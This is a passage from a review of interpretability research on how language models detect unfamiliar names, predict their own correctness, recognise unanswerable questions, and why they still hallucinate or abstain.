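| Known-name latent | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the single latents was statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 148 pairs for Gemma, the test could have missed a modest effect, but a large one is unlikely. The method can detect large effects. In another model, a set of features for grammatical number accounted for about 95% of the gap in both directions.

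The average difference has much more influence, but its effects differ between the two models. In Llama, giving a known name the unknown name's value almost produces the usual rate of abstention, but removing that value from an unknown name changes little, possibly because Llama holds the same information in several places and later layers make up for the loss of one copy. In Gemma, removing the value matters more than adding it, which suggests that abstention requires this signal and something else. The average difference may also include fame, or any other property that separates the two groups of names, so it may not measure familiarity alone.

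These results are compatible with the large drop in abstention that Ferrando and colleagues saw when they deleted the direction from all the model's weights. Che and Li found a similar contrast for a direction that controls refusal to follow instructions. Setting it to zero at one layer and token reduced refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. So the unknown-name direction may affect abstention at many layers and tokens at once. But deleting a direction from an entire model can also disturb other computations that use it.

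The attention result is more reliable than the headline refusal rates. For the detailed comparisons with random latents, Ferrando and colleagues used a steering strength of 100 in Gemma, about a quarter of the strength they used to make the model abstain. By Che and Li's conversion, this raises the unknown-name latent by about 28, near the top of its ordinary range rather than far beyond it.

Che and Li also tested whether the known-name latent controls access to facts. They used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F" for a video game. The model answered 11.2 percentage points more questions correctly when it saw the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points of that gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The latent therefore indicates whether facts are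 available, which supports the idea that it is a distinct representation, but ordinary changes in it don't affect the model's access to those facts.

### A default that familiar names switch off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects unknown names without having to represent each one. They trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They used this network to graph which features strengthen or weaken which others on a given prompt, then tested the main links by changing the features in Claude itself.

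When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised that it could find no definitive record of him. The same model wrote that he plays pickleball when it was given only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, without the format of a conversation, so something about acting as an assistant makes it decline to answer.

The graph for the apology contains two competing groups of features. One makes the model more likely to name a sport. The other, labelled "can't answer", makes it more likely to apologise, and here its effect is stronger. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate the "can't answer" group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

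A familiar name switches the default off. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general ones labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". A model built this way can detect that it does not recognise Michael Batkin without any representation of him, because the default stays on when no features for the names it has learned are active.

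Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer about Jordan, although they appear to promote declining in the graph. The changes also had to be large relative to the features' normal values, a weakness that Che and Li later found in the Gemma experiments too. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

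*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* bases its evidence on a few selected prompts. It reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples are successes. These examples show that a circuit for detecting unfamiliar names can exist in a commercial model, but not how often Claude relies on it.

The Claude study comes closer than the Gemma study to showing a causal route separate from recall. In Claude's graph, the features that promote naming a sport are separate from those that promote an apology, and the two groups compete to determine the output. In Gemma, the signal works partly by reducing how much the extraction heads take from the name, so its effect is harder to distinguish from a failure of recall. Neither study tested whether a model made to decline could still produce the fact in another way.

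### Detecting an unknown name without declining

Recognition does not tightly control abstention in Gemma, which can separate real names from invented ones but often still answers questions about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 fifty questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, yet the model invented answers to most of the questions about things that don't exist.

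Perfect separation is less impressive here because names like Norlandia are easy to spot. The length of the model's initial vector for the name, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the cases correctly. But a probe also distinguished common real entities from obscure ones almost perfectly, and their names look more alike.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to use detection to make the model refuse. They took the average difference between hidden states for invented and real cases, which separated the two perfectly, and added it to the residual stream, but the model refused less often. Amplifying a latent for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't change the number of refusals. But a direction built from words that tend to open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. That direction pushes the model towards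 the wording of a refusal, so its success is weak evidence about whether a signal of unfamiliarity normally causes the model to refuse.

This seems to conflict with Che and Li's finding that an average difference accounts for much of Gemma's abstention. But Che and Li measured at the last token of the name, where recognition takes place, whereas Galeone and colleagues measured at the last token of the whole prompt, by which point the model has begun computing its reply. Near the output, the strongest influence in Gemma was a tendency to repeat the name from the question. The component of the hidden state that distinguished real from invented things was about a twelfth the size of the rest.

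Models differ in how they respond to unfamiliar names. In the same study, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about invented things, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined about 40%. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognised people and other entities. Some models usually answered "unknown" when they didn't recognise a name, while others never did and always produced a confident biography. Training a model to recognise names therefore doesn't determine what it will do when it doesn't recognise one.

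Attempts to use the signal to improve that behaviour have had mixed results. In Qwen3.6-27B, Vicentino found that steering with a single latent did not make refusals match what the model knew. Removing 200 latents together had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it made the model worse at answering rather than controlling its caution. On supposedly known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none. Since the model answered only 8% correctly before the change, it is also hard to tell what "known" meant in this experiment.

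There is little evidence on languages other than English. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for the Claude mechanism in the base model, in English and Arabic. Known and unknown names produced different predictions in both languages, but the model did not decline by default, which fits the idea that this default comes from chat training. Copying features from a prompt about Michael Jordan into one about Michael Batkin, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%.

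The 4,697 features copied in that experiment were all those active for Jordan and not for Batkin, so they presumably include features for basketball itself. The result therefore doesn't show that recognition features cause inventions. The post's search for a general recognition signal found 106 features that were active for three famous people and for none of the invented ones, but deleting these had less effect than deleting random features. In Arabic, the same copying method worked over a narrower range of strengths for Jordan, and for the Eiffel Tower it promoted Dubai, which was the model's own wrong answer in that language. Three entities are too few to establish whether Arabic and English share a familiarity signal, but the Eiffel Tower result shows that features linked to a familiar name can push a model towards an error.

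### A familiar name with a missing fact

The mechanism in Claude should fail when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default but the model lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues found such a case when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that other people wrote. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

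Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the question about Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, but more weakly. They suppressed the features that lead Claude to decline. When the researchers weakened these "known entity" and "known answer" features enough, Claude declined to name a paper. In the question about Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active, and switching them on made Claude invent an answer.

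So the label "known answer" overstates what the features detect. They were active for Karpathy although Claude gave a wrong answer, and the simplest explanation is that they respond to the name or the general topic rather than to the requested fact. This single example shows how a working recognition signal can help cause a hallucination, which is a different failure from lacking the signal, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way. False answers that come from strong associations with a famous subject may involve the same weakness.

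To catch such errors, a model needs a signal about the answer to the particular question. One candidate is the error-predicting latent that Ferrando and colleagues found, which has an AUROC of 0.73. It comes from Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one they used for names, because no suitable autoencoder was available for the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2. They took hidden states at the token just before the answer begins, left out questions on which the model abstained, and compared each latent's activation before right and wrong answers. As with names, they scored each latent by its weakest result across entity types and chose the one with the highest score. This time the score was a t-statistic, which is the difference in average activation divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They had to leave out basketball players because the model declined nearly all of those questions.

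The latent that predicts the model's wrong answers is also active in ordinary text on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. This suggests that the model uses related representations for information missing from a text and for questions it is likely to get wrong. But the latent may predict errors partly because it tracks familiarity, since models make more mistakes about obscure entities. If it tracks individual answers, it should separate right from wrong answers about the same person or film.

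It is also unclear whether the latent influences what the model does, because Ferrando and colleagues tested it only as a predictor. A test of other latents gives some reason to doubt that it does. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examined 300 latents selected partly because their activity correlated with correctness. Deleting them one at a time changed calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Steering with the 50 to 300 most useful of them together didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and often made both worse.

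## Does recognising a name mean knowing the answer?

Claude recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and then credited him with a paper that other people wrote. Errors like this are a good test of the view that internal signals of knowledge are only traces of recall. If that view is right, the errors should look much like correct answers inside the model. The main evidence for this view comes from Cheang and colleagues. But other researchers have found hidden states that predict correctness, in some cases even among competing answers to one question, where the subject's fame can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

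### Sorting errors by their source

A strong link between Barack Obama and Chicago helps a model name the city where he taught law, but leads it to give the wrong birthplace. (Cheang and colleagues give "studied in the city of Chicago" as the true completion, but Obama studied elsewhere.) Errors about obscure people have a different source. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" because Portland is a city.

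The example of Obama and Chicago is only an illustration, because Cheang and colleagues left birthplaces out of their experiment. An answer about a place can be right at one level of detail and wrong at another, so they asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth instead. They gave 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is" to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

To find the source of each error, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. A large shift means that the prediction depended on the name. Errors with a shift above the average for correct answers counted as associated hallucinations, and those below it as unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406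 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well various detectors could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The scores for LLaMA-3-8B are AUROCs:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
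| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every method did much worse on associated errors, including on Mistral-7B. Training on both kinds of error didn't solve the problem, and it lowered the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The similarity between hidden states suggests why. When a model knows little about a person, little information travels from the name to the last token, so the last token's hidden state depends mostly on the wording of the prompt and is similar from one person to the next. By layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B, the average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. It was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, because information specific to each person had made the states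 differ.

Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. Among the least viewed third or so of people on Wikipedia, LLaMA's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. Among the most viewed, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%, so most errors were still unassociated. Associated errors make up 16% of errors in the whole dataset, but users probably ask more about famous people, so they may make up a larger share of errors in practice.

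Refusal training gave similar results. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each false answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly. When they trained the model on associated errors instead, refusals of new questions of that kind rose only to 33%.

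### How much of the overlap comes from the labels?

Part of this result follows from the sorting method. If a model gives one name a probability of 80% and blocking attention to the subject cuts this to 5%, the shift is large. If the model had spread its predictions over many names, giving none more than 6%, blocking attention could change little. The method therefore tends to label confident errors as associated, and we should expect an answer's probability to be a poor way to separate these errors from correct answers.

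Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention results follow partly from the labels, and they offer other interventions as independent checks. For example, corrupting the name's hidden states changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors but weakly for unassociated errors. This check is not fully independent, because information about the name reaches the last token mainly through the attention that they blocked to create the labels. The length of the name's hidden state, which was nearly the same for associated errors and correct answers, is better evidence because the model computes much of it before that attention takes place. Page views are better still, because they don't come from the model.

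Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also found that probes had trouble with errors that a model makes consistently, but they did so without intervening on attention. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from four models and sorted the questions into categories by how the answers varied. They then trained probes to recognise each category from the hidden states of the model's single most likely answer. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. However, these probes had to separate each category from all the others, not just from correct answers.

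The labels also make the best score on associated errors, 0.69, hard to interpret. All the associated errors have shifts above the average for correct answers, while many correct answers have shifts below it. If half of the correct answers are below that average and the rest have shifts similar to those of the associated errors, a detector that simply flagged large shifts as errors would score about 0.75. A probe could therefore beat chance without detecting whether an answer is true. Comparing associated errors with correct answers that have equally large shifts would remove this problem.

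The same reasoning doesn't account for the result for unassociated errors. Under the same assumption, the labels would guarantee a detector that measured the shift perfectly an AUROC of at least about 0.75, but the best probe reached 0.93.

The paper's claims have become more modest since the first version, published in October 2025 and titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. The revised title is a question, and its subtitle states that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. The abstract now describes the hidden states of associated errors and correct answers as largely overlapping. The revised wording fits the evidence better than the original title's flat denial, although the paper's discussion of the detectors still concludes that they capture the use of stored knowledge and not correctness.

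### Predicting success from the question alone

If hidden states reflect recall, they should still help predict correctness, because models usually answer better when they have more to recall. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer, and then checked whether that answer was correct.

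Their probe is very simple. It averages the hidden states for questions that the model answered correctly, does the same for those it got wrong, and takes the difference:

w = μ(correct) − μ(wrong)

A new question with hidden state h gets the score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score measures how far h lies towards the correct side. About 160 questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of more than 48,000.

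Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only the text of the question, in the form of a numerical summary from a separate OpenAI model. The ranges below are AUROCs across the six models:

| Questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text | Stated confidence |
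|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier predicted successes slightly better than the hidden-state probe for five of the six models, even without access to the models. But the text classifier transferred poorly. On the questions about people, cities and medals, the hidden-state direction beat both alternatives in 17 of 18 comparisons.

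Hidden states therefore contain useful information that the text classifier did not learn, but that information could still be familiarity. A model may represent fame in much the same way for people and cities, while a text classifier trained on trivia may learn which topics are hard. The comparison didn't include page views, which did nearly as well as the probes on Cheang and colleagues' unassociated errors.

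The most extreme scores from Mistral 7B seem to reflect how familiar a name is. The model's correct answers about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored very high, but so did its wrong answer about A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, which was 1892 instead of 1882. Its correct answer about the British actor Jim Carter scored very low. If the direction measured correctness, the answer about Milne should not have scored higher than the one about Carter, though a few extreme cases can't establish what the direction measures in general.

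The direction is also related to abstention. Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt urged them to answer, and these questions had even lower scores than the ones they answered wrongly. This makes sense if the models abstain when recall is very weak.

The same direction predicted success on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone does not explain the near-chance results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A word problem takes several steps, and the probe reads the hidden state before the model has taken any of them. At that point, it may not yet be determined whether the model will make a mistake in a later step.

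### Reading the answer itself

A probe that reads only the question can't compare two possible answers, such as Chicago and Honolulu, because it would give both the same score. Orgad and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They let four models answer freely, used another program to find the answer within each reply, and trained a linear probe at several positions.

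On TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question predicted with an AUROC of 0.76 whether Mistral-7B-Instruct would answer correctly. The AUROC was 0.85 at the last token of the answer and 0.71 at the end of the whole reply. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.77 at the end of the question to 0.83 at the answer. So most of the information that predicts correctness on trivia questions is available before the model answers, and the answer adds a modest amount.

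Some of that extra information is also present in the model's token probabilities. For the instruction-tuned models, the probe at the answer outperformed the best score based on these probabilities. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the lowest probability among the answer's tokens did as well as the probe, with an AUROC of 0.82 for both. Instruction tuning may make token probabilities less informative, which would leave a probe more room to improve on them. The probe's advantage was also larger on some tasks that don't involve recalling facts, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to.

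If these probes detected truth in general, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested every pairing of ten datasets, which covered trivia, films, maths, common sense and film reviews. The transferred probes rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no training on any dataset. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer. Each score was the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, which allows for a signal that reverses between tasks but also means that no score could fall below 0.5.

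The probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. Probes for trivia, films and questions that combine several facts worked to some extent on one another's datasets, as did probes for different kinds of common-sense reasoning. The direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also transferred among factual questions but not to word problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truthfulness. For factual questions, a shared signal of recall strength would explain the same pattern.

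### Right answers that a model never gives

The strongest evidence that hidden states contain more than recall strength comes from comparing different answers to the same question. These answers share a subject, so its fame can't explain why a probe ranks one above another. Orgad and colleagues had their probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried: trivia, maths and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer.

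*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared far more answers per question to test whether models store facts that they fail to express.

They define how well a model knows the answer to a question q relative to some way of scoring answers:

K(q) = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

K is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. It is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

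Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model produced 1,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, and another model graded them. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct.

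The probe gave a higher K than any other score for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best alternative's, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer worked better than using the probability that it would produce the answer, so checking drew on some knowledge that the model failed to express when generating answers.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, while the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability close to 0 and never appeared in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. This looks like an associated hallucination in which the model also contained evidence against its answer.

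In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model never generated it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also never generated a correct answer in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking puts the right answer above three wrong ones a quarter of the time.

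The probe was still far from reliable at identifying correct answers. The models' ordinary answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 44.3%, so the probe failed to pick the right answer in almost half of the questions where the model had produced it. Adding the reference answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

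It is also unclear how the probe ranks answers. It was trained on questions the model could answer, by comparing the model's correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. It may have learned to detect a well-supported link between a subject and an answer, and the model may store the correct link even when it usually gives a different answer. If so, the probe would be detecting stored knowledge of the fact, which doesn't require a separate ability to judge truth.

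Multiple-choice questions show a similar gap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The probe for the right option was more accurate than the model on every benchmark, and the probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. But the researchers trained a new probe on each benchmark, so it could have learned patterns in that benchmark's answers that the model had no reason to use.

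But a high probe score does not always mean that a model has hidden knowledge. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. On multiple-choice questions about entities that appear exactly once in that data, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 54% of the time, while a linear probe scored 84%. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the model holds rare facts but fails to express them. However, the 84% measures how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones. A model's hidden states could show which questions it got wrong without containing the correct answers.

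Ye and colleagues' result is more useful as evidence about correctness prediction. Every entity in this group appears equally often in the training data, so differences in frequency can't explain which questions the model gets right, though differences in how easy the options are to guess still could. On questions about events after the model's training, which it could answer correctly only by guessing or inference, the probe scored between 61% and 64%, but only about 51%, close to chance, for the 32-billion-parameter model. Ye and colleagues had removed every question that any of their models could answer without the options, so many of the remaining correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a probe would have little basis for predicting.

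Even when a probe can predict a model's errors, the model may not use the same information to correct them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3 models' hidden states partway through a maths problem to predict whether they would solve it. When the probe predicted failure, they had the model write and answer a question about its work, then revise the step. The revisions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to make a wrong one correct.

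### Familiarity, recall strength or correctness

These studies all predict correct answers, but they control for different things, and that determines what we can conclude about the signal.

| Study | Where the probe reads | What stays the same between right and wrong answers | Most likely signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | End of the question | Little | Familiarity and recall strength |
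| Cheang and colleagues, associated errors | Name, or end of the prompt | Fame, roughly | Recall strength |
| Orgad and colleagues, detecting errors | The answer | The task | Recall strength, with some information about the answer |
| Orgad and colleagues, choosing among samples | The answer | The whole question | Correctness, or support for that answer |
| Ye and colleagues, rare entities | Not tied to one position here | Frequency in training data | Recall strength or ease of guessing |
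| Gekhman and colleagues | After a proposed answer | The whole question | Correctness, or support for that answer |

Familiarity with a name differs from how strongly a model recalls facts about the person. A model may recognise Milne's name easily but recall his birth year only weakly. A probe at the end of the question probably combines the two signals.

Gekhman and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues with their 30 samples, compared answers to the same question, so neither the fame of the subject nor the difficulty of the question can explain their results. The results count against the strongest version of the recall view, in which hidden states contain nothing about correctness beyond how strongly the model recalls its answer. They don't show that the model has this information when it decides whether to answer, because both probes need a candidate answer. A model that wrongly expects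 to know Obama's birthplace might still rank Honolulu above Chicago if it were given both, but it would have to come up with Honolulu itself to use that ability when deciding whether to abstain.

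## Do models represent that a question has no answer, and why do they answer anyway?

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good reply says so. They differ from questions like where Obama was born, which has a correct answer that a model misses if it says Chicago. Researchers often use unanswerable questions to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge, but noticing that a question is unanswerable is a different ability from noticing one's own ignorance.

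### Three reasons not to answer

Sometimes the text supplied with a question doesn't contain the answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) gives the example of a passage that places Norman architecture in England before Early Gothic, followed by a question about which style came after Early Gothic. A model might still have learned in training that the Decorated style came next, so "unanswerable" here doesn't imply that the model lacks the fact.

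In other cases, the question rests on a false premise, such as that LeBron James won the Tour de France, or asks about something made up. The only good reply is to reject the premise. Benchmarks often also include questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics.

The remaining case is a question that has an answer, but one this model can't give, such as when an obscure reserve player was born. Only this case tests self-knowledge in the strict sense, because the right response depends on which model is asked.

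Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, shows how far self-knowledge and the ability to spot unanswerable questions can come apart. The study used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, and five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Wagner trained simple classifiers on each model's confidence in its answer and on its hidden state at the end of the question. Some classifiers predicted whether the model would answer an answerable question correctly, and others predicted whether a question was answerable at all. The ranges are AUROCs across the five models:

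| Source of the signal | Will the answer be correct? | Is the question answerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The answerability probe's score barely depended on whether the model knew the answer. In the smaller Gemma 2, the average score was 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The labels alone don't explain this grouping, because when Wagner trained the probe without the questions the model got wrong, it still placed them much closer to the correctly answered ones than to the unanswerable ones. A probe like this could help a model reject an unanswerable question, but it would rarely detect that the model lacks a fact.

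### Early evidence from reading comprehension

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, were among the first to show that models can encode that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. They gave three models, with 11 to 30 billion parameters, questions paired with texts that might not contain the answer. They scored only whether the models declined at the right times, using F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified.

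When the prompt included a hint that the question might be unanswerable, the F1 of Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, rose from 46.3 to 92.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about single paragraphs. It rose from 6.8 to 67.3 on MuSiQue, where answering requires combining several paragraphs. Scores on answerable questions fell by about 8% on average, but the models could evidently distinguish many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and had answered them anyway because the prompt didn't mention that a question might be unanswerable.

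Replies that the models generated but did not output also suggest that models represent when a question has no answer. Beam search generates text by keeping several candidate replies and outputting the most probable one. Slobodkin and colleagues checked whether any of the final candidates called the question unanswerable. With three candidates, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4 without lowering its accuracy on answerable questions.

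They also trained linear probes on the final layer at the first token of the reply, using 800 examples from each dataset. Without the hint, the probes had F1 scores between 75.5 and 90.4. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well. Baseline probes trained on the model's initial vector for the same token scored below 50. This baseline is weak because that vector contains information about only one token, so it can't show how much a classifier could learn from the wording of the whole question.

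They then erased the signal from Flan-UL2, as in amnesic probing, by making the smallest change to its hidden states that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the label. The model became much worse at declining to answer (F1 on SQuAD fell from 50.1 to 31.2) and slightly worse at answering answerable questions (exact-match accuracy fell from 87.1% to 82.0%). But they erased the signal in the last layer, just before the model chose its first word. By then, the signal may have been mostly a preparation to write "unanswerable", which is closer to the decision than to a judgement about the question.

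### What a probe can learn from the wording

In SelfAware, the answerable questions come from trivia collections, while many of the unanswerable ones are philosophical, hypothetical or about the future. A classifier could separate the two groups by learning that questions about names and dates are usually answerable and questions about the meaning of things usually aren't. In Wagner's sample, a classifier that used only which words a question contained, and no language model, had an AUROC of 0.87.

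Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, got 0.94 with a similar word-based classifier on both SelfAware and Known-Unknown Questions (KUQ), another popular benchmark. A word-based classifier trained on either benchmark also worked on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.9. So if both benchmarks have the same flaw, transfer between them is weak evidence of a general signal.

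A better control is to keep the question's wording the same. Kamiński and colleagues built pairs from MuSiQue in which the same question appears once with all the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with a crucial paragraph replaced by a similar one. The word-based classifier scored 0.48 on these pairs, about chance, but probes on six open models still detected the missing information. Probes trained on SQuAD also transferred to MuSiQue, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. Similar controls worked for maths problems with a missing quantity. The evidence is therefore strong that models have an internal signal for information missing from a text or a problem.

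Open questions are harder to control in this way. Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that they could predict from a question's words, then trained new probes on what was left. These probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so word choice doesn't account for the whole signal, although style or topic might explain some of the rest.

They also asked whether models use one signal for all kinds of unanswerable question. Probes trained on SelfAware were close to chance at spotting maths problems with missing information, which suggests separate signals. But after they removed the effect of word choice, transfer became noticeably better than chance in three of the six models. The result also changed with the layer and the dataset, and they left the question open.

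Questions with false premises are a more natural test, since people ask them unintentionally. Wagner used 500 such questions and 500 ordinary ones from CREPE, a collection of questions posted on a Reddit forum. Both kinds come from the same forum and similar dates, so their wording does little to distinguish them.

| Signal | AUROC for detecting a false premise, across five models |
|---|---|
| Words in the question | 0.59 |
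| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Trained probe on the hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The internal signal outperforms every alternative but scores far below the 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware. Much of the SelfAware score therefore came from features of that benchmark. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which suggests that the two kinds of question share a modest signal. Part of that signal may depend on factual knowledge, because a model can't detect a false premise about a subject it has no information about.

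### Detecting the problem and answering anyway

A model may still answer a question when a probe can detect from its activations that the question is unanswerable. In a 2026 experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two groups. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

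In the same experiment, Llama abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a slightly higher rate than on unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions it answered also looked slightly more unanswerable internally than those it declined. One explanation is that Llama abstained when it couldn't recall a piece of trivia but treated open questions as prompts for discussion. If so, its abstentions might reflect some self-knowledge even though they don't track answerability.

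The size of this gap is uncertain. Wording alone can explain much of the probe's accuracy, and it may be better to discuss whether people invented mathematics than to refuse. A small model also judged which replies counted as abstentions, and the experimenters checked only 15 of its judgements by hand.

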